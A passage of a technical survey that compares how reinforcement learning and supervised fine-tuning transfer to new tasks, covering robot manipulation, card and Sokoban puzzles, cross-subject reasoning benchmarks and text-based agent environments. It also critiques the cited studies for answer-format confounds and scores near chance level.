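| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | With steering as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
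| Stack cubes on a cluttered table | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Put unfamiliar fruit in a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected failures. They also made the set of good examples two-thirds larger, so some of the improvement may come from having more examples. Steering raised success on two familiar tasks by 10 and 12 points even without any corrected attempts. In 50 trials of picking up a cube with a real arm, turning steering on raised success from 50% to 92%.

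Recoveries alone can't explain why this worked and the LEAF training did not. LEAF's successful recordings probably contained many recoveries too, since 87% of the first-attempt successes by GPT-6 Astra, one of its best agents, included a repaired error. The difference may be that Zheng and colleagues collected failures from the robot policy itself, so the corrections began in situations it was likely to reach again, much as in DAgger. LEAF's recordings came from other AI models, whose mistakes may have been quite different from π0.5's. Keeping failures in a separate generator may also have stopped them from interfering with what the model learned from successes.

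LEAF's recordings include a log of when each trap was triggered and when the robot completed or undid part of the task, so researchers could use them to test some of these explanations. They could retrain π0.5 with mistakes marked at those moments, and train it for longer so that it sees each success as often as before. They could then repeat the experiment with π0.5's own failures instead of the other models'.

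## Whether trial and error transfers further than imitation

Zheng and colleagues corrected failures that came from the robot's own policy. RL likewise trains a system on its own attempts, while SFT usually has it copy someone else's. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, argued that this difference in training greatly affects what a model can do in new situations. Their title became a slogan, and researchers have since disputed how much of the effect comes from the training method and how much from the data each method gets.

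### Cards and street directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In a card game, the model combined the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests kept the rules and changed only the pictures.

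The researchers gave a Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation:

| What was new in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values (cards shown as pictures) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Names of directions (streets described in text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
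| Names of directions (streets shown as pictures) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Cities other than New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The usual explanation is that RL learns from many varied attempts and SFT from a few fixed demonstrations. Suppose the cards are 2, 3, 4 and a king worth 10, and the target is 24. A demonstration might give the answer 3 × 10 − 4 − 2, and a model can imitate it by learning which formula goes with which cards. A model trained by RL tries many formulas, perhaps including 10 + 2 × (3 + 4), and gets a score for each. If the king is then worth 13, both formulas fail, and the model needs a new one, such as 13 + 2 × 4 + 3. Practice at trying and checking sums helps it find one.

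RL's gains on new card values were small and depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. RL added 6 points when the model was allowed up to ten tries, but only half a point when it had one. RL also failed in every run without initial SFT, because the untrained model rambled, and it could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The experiments therefore compare adding RL after SFT with adding more SFT.

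### A robot that tries again

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a simulated robot arm that puts objects into containers. A planning program supplied the demonstrations for SFT. SFT's performance stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations, although the researchers tried up to 64,000. RL, which started from a model trained on 140 demonstrations, did about as well as SFT in familiar conditions and 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables.

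RL overtook SFT in the unfamiliar conditions after about 400,000 steps of practice. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 315,000 steps, and adding more demonstrations did not help, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

RL's advantage over SFT depended on what had changed since training. RL was no better at handling unfamiliar tables or visual noise. It was better with unfamiliar objects, and much better when the arm or the object started in a new position or the object moved during the attempt. The RL policy had learned to recover from a failed grasp, while the SFT policy continued despite the failure. During training, the RL policy's attempts had also covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles than the planner's demonstrations.

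This fits the earlier DAgger results, in which records of recovering from mistakes helped far more than additional smooth demonstrations. But it also means Liu and colleagues compared RL with a narrow kind of imitation. They acknowledge that human demonstrations might be more varied than the planner's.

### Learning to ignore the instructions

In the street task, SFT cut accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3% when the names of the directions changed. Guessing among the few permitted moves would probably do better, so the model may still have been answering with compass directions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, October 2025) tested this kind of explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

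After training on Sokoban with moves called up, down, left and right, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 98% of the time with those names, but never when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the prompt used the new names but answers were scored by the old ones, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still play the game, but it had learned to ignore instructions that never changed in training.

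Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts, for example by using four random words for the moves in each Sokoban example. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 0% | 19% | 6% |
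| SFT on bare answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| RL | 69% | 10% | 80% |

The last column uses the same new card values as Chu and colleagues' test. Varying the prompts made almost no difference there, but worked reasoning made a large difference. A fixed prompt therefore explains why models ignored new names for old moves, but models also needed practice at working out the answer to handle new card values.

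With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on nearly every test. The main exception was a game with five cards, in which a Llama model solved 37% after RL and 23% after SFT. However, the worked reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT was partly copying solutions learned through RL.

### Hard questions, short training and weak models

RL also trains on a different selection of questions, because GRPO in effect skips those that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this selection explains much of RL's advantage in models that read images.

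They sorted training questions by how many of eight attempts the model got right. SFT on questions it had failed every time raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on artistic versions of similar objects. On average across four tests with unfamiliar images or wording, the model scored 57.6 after SFT on all the questions, 59.5 after RL, and 60.4 after SFT on only those it sometimes got right. The differences are small, but the order was the same for a smaller model. Researchers don't agree on whether to leave hard examples out. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that remove them and others that give them extra weight.

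Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) that many comparisons stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long, correct solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, little better on some other tests, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Scores on several tests fell before they recovered, so a researcher who stopped during the dip would conclude that SFT does not transfer.

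The result also depended on the data and the model. Training on shorter human solutions to the same problems, many of mixed quality, lowered the programming score to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the long solutions, even in mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model also became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on the long solutions.

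Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, an RL method, on the same problems and with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to reward design.

### Giving imitation as many attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined another difference, which was that RL had trained on eight rollouts per problem and SFT on one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by RL, then trained other copies by SFT on larger and larger sets of solutions. Some solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and others from the RL-trained copy. They tested every copy on twelve general tests, including ones of science, planning and common sense.

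RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem, written by the RL-trained copy, reached 38.7. The researchers then matched the data to RL's in stages:

| What they matched to RL | Size of the SFT dataset | Result on the general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that RL had solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than one solution for every problem |
| Number of correct rollouts | 39,623 | Slightly below RL |
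| All rollouts, including 98,641 incorrect ones | 138,264 | About equal to RL |

With the full number of rollouts, SFT on the RL-trained copy's solutions scored 43.7. SFT on a mixture with 10% of its data from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, which is 0.6 points above RL, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better than RL. But each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so that lead could easily be chance, and they trained each model only once. With a different base model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, so it is safer to call the two methods equal.

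Incorrect solutions can help because many of their steps are sound, but adding them here also brought new problems into the dataset. The full dataset has eight rollouts for each of about 17,300 problems, and RL had solved only about 10,000 of these. The other 7,300 or so have only incorrect rollouts, and they account for more than half of all incorrect rollouts in the dataset. The final gain could therefore come from the sound steps, the broader set of problems, or both.

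Longer training alone does not explain the gain. Hou and colleagues also trained on smaller sets of solutions, repeated to use about the same computation, and general scores were lower than after one pass through the full set. Ren and colleagues found the reverse with their long solutions. Eight passes through 2,500 of them gave 59.9% on science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Solutions unlike a model's own writing may take more repetition to learn, but neither experiment tests this.

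### The 138 methods

To find out what the extra rollouts added, Hou and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, label the methods used in each one. After merging similar labels, they had 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic, the pigeonhole principle and proof by contradiction. A few were very common and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rarest fifth of methods.

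That result partly reflects how the methods are counted. A method that appears 60 times in a dataset with one rollout per problem would appear about 480 times with eight and pass the threshold without any increase in variety. The labels are also broad, and one of them is "other".

A second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a model on rollouts that used only common methods, and compared it with a model whose data included rare ones:

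| Test and training data | Uses of rare methods | Uses in correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, common methods only | 455 | 40 | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro, rare methods included | 550 | 108 | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro+, common methods only | 431 | 21 | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro+, rare methods included | 589 | 84 | 14% |

Training on rare methods made the model use them somewhat more often, which suggests that it learned something from them. Its accuracy changed more, but the rare methods may not have caused that change. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on common methods did no better than that, even when it used a rare method.

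Hou and colleagues also prove, for a very small transformer, that RL teaches it all the correct answers to a question equally, while SFT mainly teaches it the ones that are common in the training data. The proof averages over every answer the model could give, but in practice RL samples only a few. Zhu and colleagues found that only rewarding correct samples can make a model lose solutions it could previously find.

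### How much of the gap is answer format?

Several of Hou and colleagues' SFT models scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro. That is far below chance, so most of their answers must have been missing or in a form the checker could not parse. The mathematics training required the final answer in a box, and the checker may not have extracted answers from there. Very long responses could also have hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

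Hou and colleagues give all twelve scores for the models trained on one solution per problem, so it is possible to recalculate the averages without MMLU-Pro and its variant, MMLU-Pro+:

| Training | MMLU-Pro | Average of all 12 tests | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained copy | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
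| SFT, 70% from that copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

On the other ten tests, SFT with the mixture was already level with RL, even with only one solution per problem. SFT on the RL-trained copy's solutions was 1.6 points behind RL instead of 5. Most of the gap that the larger datasets closed was therefore on two closely related tests where format seems to be a serious problem. Some of that gap may still be a real difference in reasoning, and regrading the answers by hand would show whether it is.

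The same doubt applies to RL's own gains, because the base model's 9.2 on MMLU-Pro is also no better than guessing. Nearly nine tenths of RL's total improvement came from four of the twelve tests: the two versions of MMLU-Pro, a planning test and a mixture of hard reasoning tasks. The average score on the other eight rose by only 1.7 points. RL may have preserved or taught a readable way of answering, which is useful but is not the broad transfer of reasoning that the slogan implies.

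### What is left of the claim

In these experiments, SFT transferred well when its data had varied prompts, worked reasoning and enough solutions, and when training continued long enough. These results leave little support for the idea that imitation can only memorize.

But much of the data that made SFT competitive came from RL. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from an RL-trained model, and Hou and colleagues' best datasets consisted mostly of rollouts from the RL-trained copy. SFT on 138,264 solutions from Qwen3-14B alone still scored only 36.7, about 7 points below RL, though format may again account for part of the gap. RL therefore seems better at producing useful training data, including attempts close to what the model would do itself, and SFT can then pass on much of the benefit to another copy.

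The claim that trial and error transfers further than imitation is stronger for robots, because their demonstrations often leave out recoveries from mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not train an SFT policy on the RL policy's attempts, so it is unclear whether the robot had to learn by trial and error itself or only needed records of another policy's attempts.

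## From one reasoning subject to another

The RL model in Hou and colleagues' study was trained only on mathematics, and most of its improvement on general tests came from a few where the answer format may have affected scores. Other researchers have studied transfer more directly by compiling tables that show how RL training on one subject affects performance on others. Most of the tests are single questions with checkable answers, so the results may not apply to agents that work in many steps.

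### Subjects that gain from almost any training

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, June 2025) compared reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out a short program's output or input without running it). The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, each on 3,000 questions from a single subject. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training on other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly rose unless the model was trained on that subject.

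Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 questions per subject. Their logic test was knights and knaves, in which some characters always lie, others always tell the truth, and the solver works out which is which. The gains in percentage points were:

| Training subject | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA) | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
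|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Other puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics did not help as much with the puzzles, where the score reached 97.7% after training on the puzzles themselves but no more than 33% after any other training.

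The science column is harder to trust. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at about 10% and reached only 20% after mathematics training. The checker probably could not read many of its answers, and some of the gains may come from better formatting.

### What pretraining already supplied

Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to elicitation, in which RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has from pretraining. Qwen models were probably pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything brings out those abilities. They were probably pretrained on far fewer logic puzzles, so they have to learn to solve them through RL on puzzles. The gains from random rewards fit this explanation. So does a result in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), where RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring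 the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems with checked answers.

Logic and simulation might also gain little from training on other subjects only because they are hard for the model. Even within mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that such training helped much more with MATH-500 than with the harder AIME 2024. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the knights and knaves result, because a model that reaches 97.7% after practice can clearly learn the game.

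If RL only draws out existing abilities, the base model should find the same answers given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested this with models trained on all six subjects. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, in which solvers use clues to match people with houses, pets and so on, which suggests that training taught the model something new. The trained 32B model also stayed ahead of its base model on AIME, so RL may do more than draw out existing abilities even in mathematics.

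### From puzzles to algebra, and from mathematics to code

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one category of problem and tested it on others, running each experiment three times. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%.

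Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, although it barely improved at games. In a separate experiment, its score on a game left out of training rose only from 0% to 3.3%. The algebra gain therefore probably came from something more general than skill at games, such as working through a problem step by step or giving the answer in the right place. The training reward included a bonus for proper format, but without a format-only baseline, we can't tell how much that contributed.

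Stojanovski and colleagues also trained models on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested them on two established benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points, though it may have memorized some of the problems in pretraining, and a Llama model gained only 1.1. On GSM8K, which Zouak and colleagues used as a control for format, both gained half a point. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples and the MATH prompt had none, so format may again explain part of the difference between the benchmarks, although GSM8K also left less room for improvement.

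Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that mathematics training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average programming score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Of the two programming tests, the score on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while the score on MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests involve writing short programs, so a real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. The MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt had none, so the model may have become worse at handling prompts with worked examples.

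Narrower training lowered the model's programming scores more. It averaged 29.6% after training only on Countdown, the number game, and 64.2% after training on both Countdown and the more varied mathematics problems.

### Why two studies disagree about logic puzzles

Li and colleagues found that mathematics training helps with logic puzzles, and Cheng and colleagues found that it hardly does. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on zebra puzzles, which makes it possible to see where the disagreement comes from. Li and colleagues' zebra scores were:

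| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Before RL | After mathematics | After programming | After similar logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 21.5% | 31.2% | 34.6% |
| Instruct (already trained to follow instructions) | 31.5% | 29.7% | 32.1% | 36.2% |

The base version gained about 21 points from mathematics training, but it started near zero and gained even more from programming. The instruct version started at 31.5%, and mathematics training lowered its score slightly. So most of the base version's gain probably came from learning to answer in a form the checker could read.

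The prompt matters just as much. Li and colleagues gave the zebra puzzles to one model trained on knights and knaves, using three prompt templates. It scored 30.7% with the template used in training, and 16.2% and 0.6% with the other two.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two models that other teams had trained on mathematics, starting from the same base model. These scored 1.0% and 0.6%. The test gives partial credit, so even a randomly filled grid should score well above 1%. The two models probably failed to give readable answers, perhaps because the prompt differed from the one used in their training. To guard against such problems in their own single-subject runs, Cheng and colleagues used the same system prompt throughout and trained until scores stopped rising. They also found the same pattern in the 32B model.

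The zebra scores therefore don't show whether practising mathematics improves logical deduction. Li and colleagues have better evidence from knights-and-knaves puzzles, where mathematics training raised the instruct version's score from 10.1% to 25.0%.

### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested transfer to subjects further from mathematics. The first part of the study compared 18 released RL models with the models they were trained from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the training domains and fell by 3.2 points outside them, where six models improved and twelve got worse.

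Some of these changes reflect format problems, because they are too large to be changes in ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model made for programming, solved 0.5% of MBPP before RL and 76.8% after it. A Llama model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64% to 7% on a test of judging whether statements about a table are true, where guessing would get about half right. These problems distort the averages in both directions.

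In the second, better controlled part, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other fields of knowledge. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own subject. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but training on either mathematics or programming lowered the average score on tests of law, medicine, finance and general facts. Training on the other fields of knowledge helped with mathematics but lowered scores on those same tests.

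Hu and colleagues conclude that gains in one subject transfer inconsistently to others and can vanish when the new subject needs a different pattern of reasoning. A mathematics solution follows definite steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence. To compare the patterns, they had a language model label each step of some sample solutions with categories such as planning, calculating and checking. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of steps, mathematics and programming differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge by 0.29, and programming and knowledge by 0.69.

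This measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training helped with mathematics but mathematics training didn't help with knowledge. Elicitation can explain the difference if mathematics is easy to draw out of a model. Elicitation may also explain why the gains were small. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and scored 84.2% on MATH-500 before RL, so there was less left to draw out.

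The evidence that mathematics training harms other knowledge is weaker than it looks from the average. The finance score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%, but the other four knowledge scores changed by less than 3 points, and two of them rose. Another model, a Llama, gained an average of 1.4 points outside mathematics after training on mathematics.

### A guaranteed minimum score

A generalization bound is a minimum score that a trained model should reach on new problems, with a stated confidence. For large models, such bounds are usually vacuous: they guarantee a score no better than guessing. This is because a model with billions of adjustable numbers could have memorized its training problems, and most bounds have to allow for that.

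In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds by limiting how much training could change the model. They trained a model by RL, then trained a copy to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Their bound is:

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

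C is the number of bits needed to write down the change to the model, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. C bits can describe only about 2^C different changes, so with enough training problems, it is unlikely that any of them would score well by luck.

For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits and m was 456,285. With 64 attempts per problem and a 5% risk, the amount subtracted is about 8.6 points. The researchers estimated training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems, which requires subtracting another 2.2 points. The model's accuracy on new problems should therefore be no more than about 11 points below its measured score. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed score was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy.

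This guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. For a different subject, the researchers need test problems with known answers from that subject, and the guaranteed score is then the test score minus about 2.4 points for sampling error. They can therefore use the guarantee to confirm transfer they have measured, but not to predict transfer to an untested subject.

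Zhu, Alur and Kang calculated such guarantees for all twelve pairs of different subjects, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. Mathematics was the best subject to train on, with a guaranteed gain of 25.9 points in general knowledge. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on another. After training on database queries, the guaranteed mathematics score was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy, which implies that measured accuracy fell by about 1.6 points.

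In Yang, Wang and colleagues' results, by contrast, mathematics scores improved after training on any subject. One likely reason is that their test was MATH-500, while the newer study's problems go up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and training on other subjects tends to raise scores less on harder tests. The answer format may also have made mathematics look like a better subject to train on, because the mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the answer in a box.

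Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that mathematics was one of the least useful subjects to train on. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, training on mathematics raised simulation scores by 5.0 points, while training on tables raised them by 14.6. They suggest that Qwen3 had already seen so much mathematics that more practice only improved a skill that was already strong. A developer therefore can't assume that training on mathematics will transfer well for every model and every test.

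### Mixing subjects

Cheng and colleagues also trained on all six subjects together. The mixture did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' study, training on a mixture beat training on any one subject on every test. Both mixtures were six times as large as the single-subject sets, so these results don't show that variety is better than volume, but they do show that the subjects interfere little with each other.

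Hu and colleagues kept the total at about 40,000 problems. Training on their mixture raised the programming score by 1.9 points over the base model but lowered the mathematics score by 3.6. The mathematics result is doubtful because two copies of the model, both listed as trained for one pass on the mathematics data, scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500.

Yang, Wang and colleagues compared training on a mix of subjects with training on one subject after another, using the same questions. For mathematics, science and logic, the average score was 71.9% with mixing and between 56.3% and 70.0% with one subject at a time, depending on the order. The order had a large effect on science scores. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8% on GPQA, but one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing.

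Mixing subjects can still weaken a specialized skill. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding mathematics and programming to puzzle training raised the overall average from 50.7% to 56.6% but lowered the puzzle average from 62.0% to 49.7%. Leaving a subject out can weaken performance on it even more. A mixture of mathematics and puzzles cut the programming average from 67.5% to 44.9%, while mixtures that included programming kept it high.

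The range of difficulty matters too. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its AIME 2024 score was 5.9 points higher but its HumanEval score was 9.2 points lower.

Yang, Liu and colleagues adjust the mixture of subjects during training, so that the model trains more on subjects whose updates change it in a similar direction to the updates from other subjects. With Qwen3-1.7B, this gave an average score of 33.9%, compared with 31.8% for an equal mixture. The model trained more on tables and less on mathematics and programming, but average scores in both still rose slightly.

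## Software agents moved from one environment to another

An agent that moves from an online shop to a simulated kitchen has to learn new commands and respond to new kinds of observations and feedback, whereas a language model trained on mathematics and then asked about law still reads questions and writes answers. Researchers have tested how well agents perform after such moves by training them in one environment and testing them in others.

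### Training in a single environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five text environments. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine. TextCraft is a game about crafting Minecraft items, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a grid world. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment by RL and tested every copy in all five. The scores were:

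| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

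Training a model in one environment raised its score there by 15 to 65 points, but raised its scores in other environments by only 3.4 points on average. The average gain in other environments was almost the same for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Skill carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

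The largest gain between environments was from SearchQA to WebShop, both of which involve searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Training on WebShop added only 2 points on SearchQA. Performance on ALFWorld was also hard to improve by training in other environments. Xi and colleagues think this is partly because ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no information about what to change.

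### Lists of valid actions

Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the cause is BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. An agent trained there may learn to pick from the list and then struggle to produce a valid action without one. The Sokoban models that ignored new names for their moves similarly relied on something that never changed in training.

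The researchers based this explanation on reading the agent's attempts, and did not retrain it with the list hidden. Some of their scores don't fit the explanation. None of the other four environments lists the valid actions, so an agent that depended on lists should have got worse in all of them, but the BabyAI agent improved by 5.6 points in TextCraft and 1.6 in ALFWorld. The pattern was different for the 3B model, whose WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after BabyAI training, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

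The 7B model's drop in WebShop is probably not a fluke of one training run, because an agent trained in TextCraft and then in BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, compared with 38.3 after TextCraft alone. BabyAI training therefore seems to lower this model's WebShop score, but the list of actions may not be the reason. Hiding the list in half of the training attempts and repeating the WebShop test would be a fairly easy way to find out.

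### Rich observations and long plans

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for the properties that make an environment good to train in. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by RL in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory that resembles ALFWorld but has more actions and longer tasks. The model almost never succeeded there at first, so they warmed it up by SFT on expert demonstrations, along with its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

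After the warm-up, RL in any one environment lowered the score in every other environment. The study therefore shows only which training environment does the least harm. Xi and colleagues saw mostly gains, perhaps because they used Qwen models, which have also improved more than Llama models after RL with random rewards.

Liu and colleagues identified two properties that seemed to matter. They measured "state information richness" by the average number of characters in an observation. They measured "planning complexity" by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. The table compares these measures with the average score in the three environments not used for training:

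| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Score elsewhere, before RL | Score elsewhere, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 26.1 | 22.3 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 16.8 |

Training on SciWorld or Sokoban did the least harm to scores in other environments, and both had fairly long observations and long attempts. WebShop's attempts were shorter, and ALFWorld's observations were much shorter. Realism did not explain the results. Training on ALFWorld, a realistic household, cut the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, even though the two environments work in similar ways. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, cut it only to 13.0.

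The second measure may have little to do with long plans. Because a failure counts as 50 steps, an environment gets a high figure if the model usually fails there. The warmed-up model solved about 14% of Sokoban tasks and 22% of ALFWorld tasks. If it succeeded equally often in the measured attempts, its successful Sokoban attempts took only about 7 steps on average, against about 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban's high figure would then come from its difficulty. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same order. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

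### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues could test the first property directly, because it is easy to make observations longer. They added irrelevant details to half of the training attempts, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, or a monitor in the kitchen that shows a shopping page. The tasks, actions and scoring stayed the same. In the experiments that started from the warmed-up model, the average scores elsewhere were:

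| Trained in | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with added details |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

The details reduced the harm in all three cases and changed the gain in the training environment by no more than 4 points. For WebShop, they almost removed the average loss.

Liu and colleagues conclude that richer observations make an agent more robust. But the added details helped most in WebShop, where observations were already about twice as long as in ALFWorld. If the amount of text were the cause, they should have helped most in ALFWorld, which has the shortest observations. The agent may instead have benefited from practice at ignoring irrelevant details, or from observations that varied more between attempts. Adding the same number of characters of relevant information would help separate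 these explanations.

The warm-up also affected how much performance the agent lost in other environments. Sokoban training lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. The warm-up did not include Sokoban, and WebShop training lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 after the warm-up but barely changed it without the warm-up. Supervised training before RL therefore seems to reduce losses in the environments it covers and increase them in others, which is a reason to cover many environments.

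### Puzzles that rely on pictures

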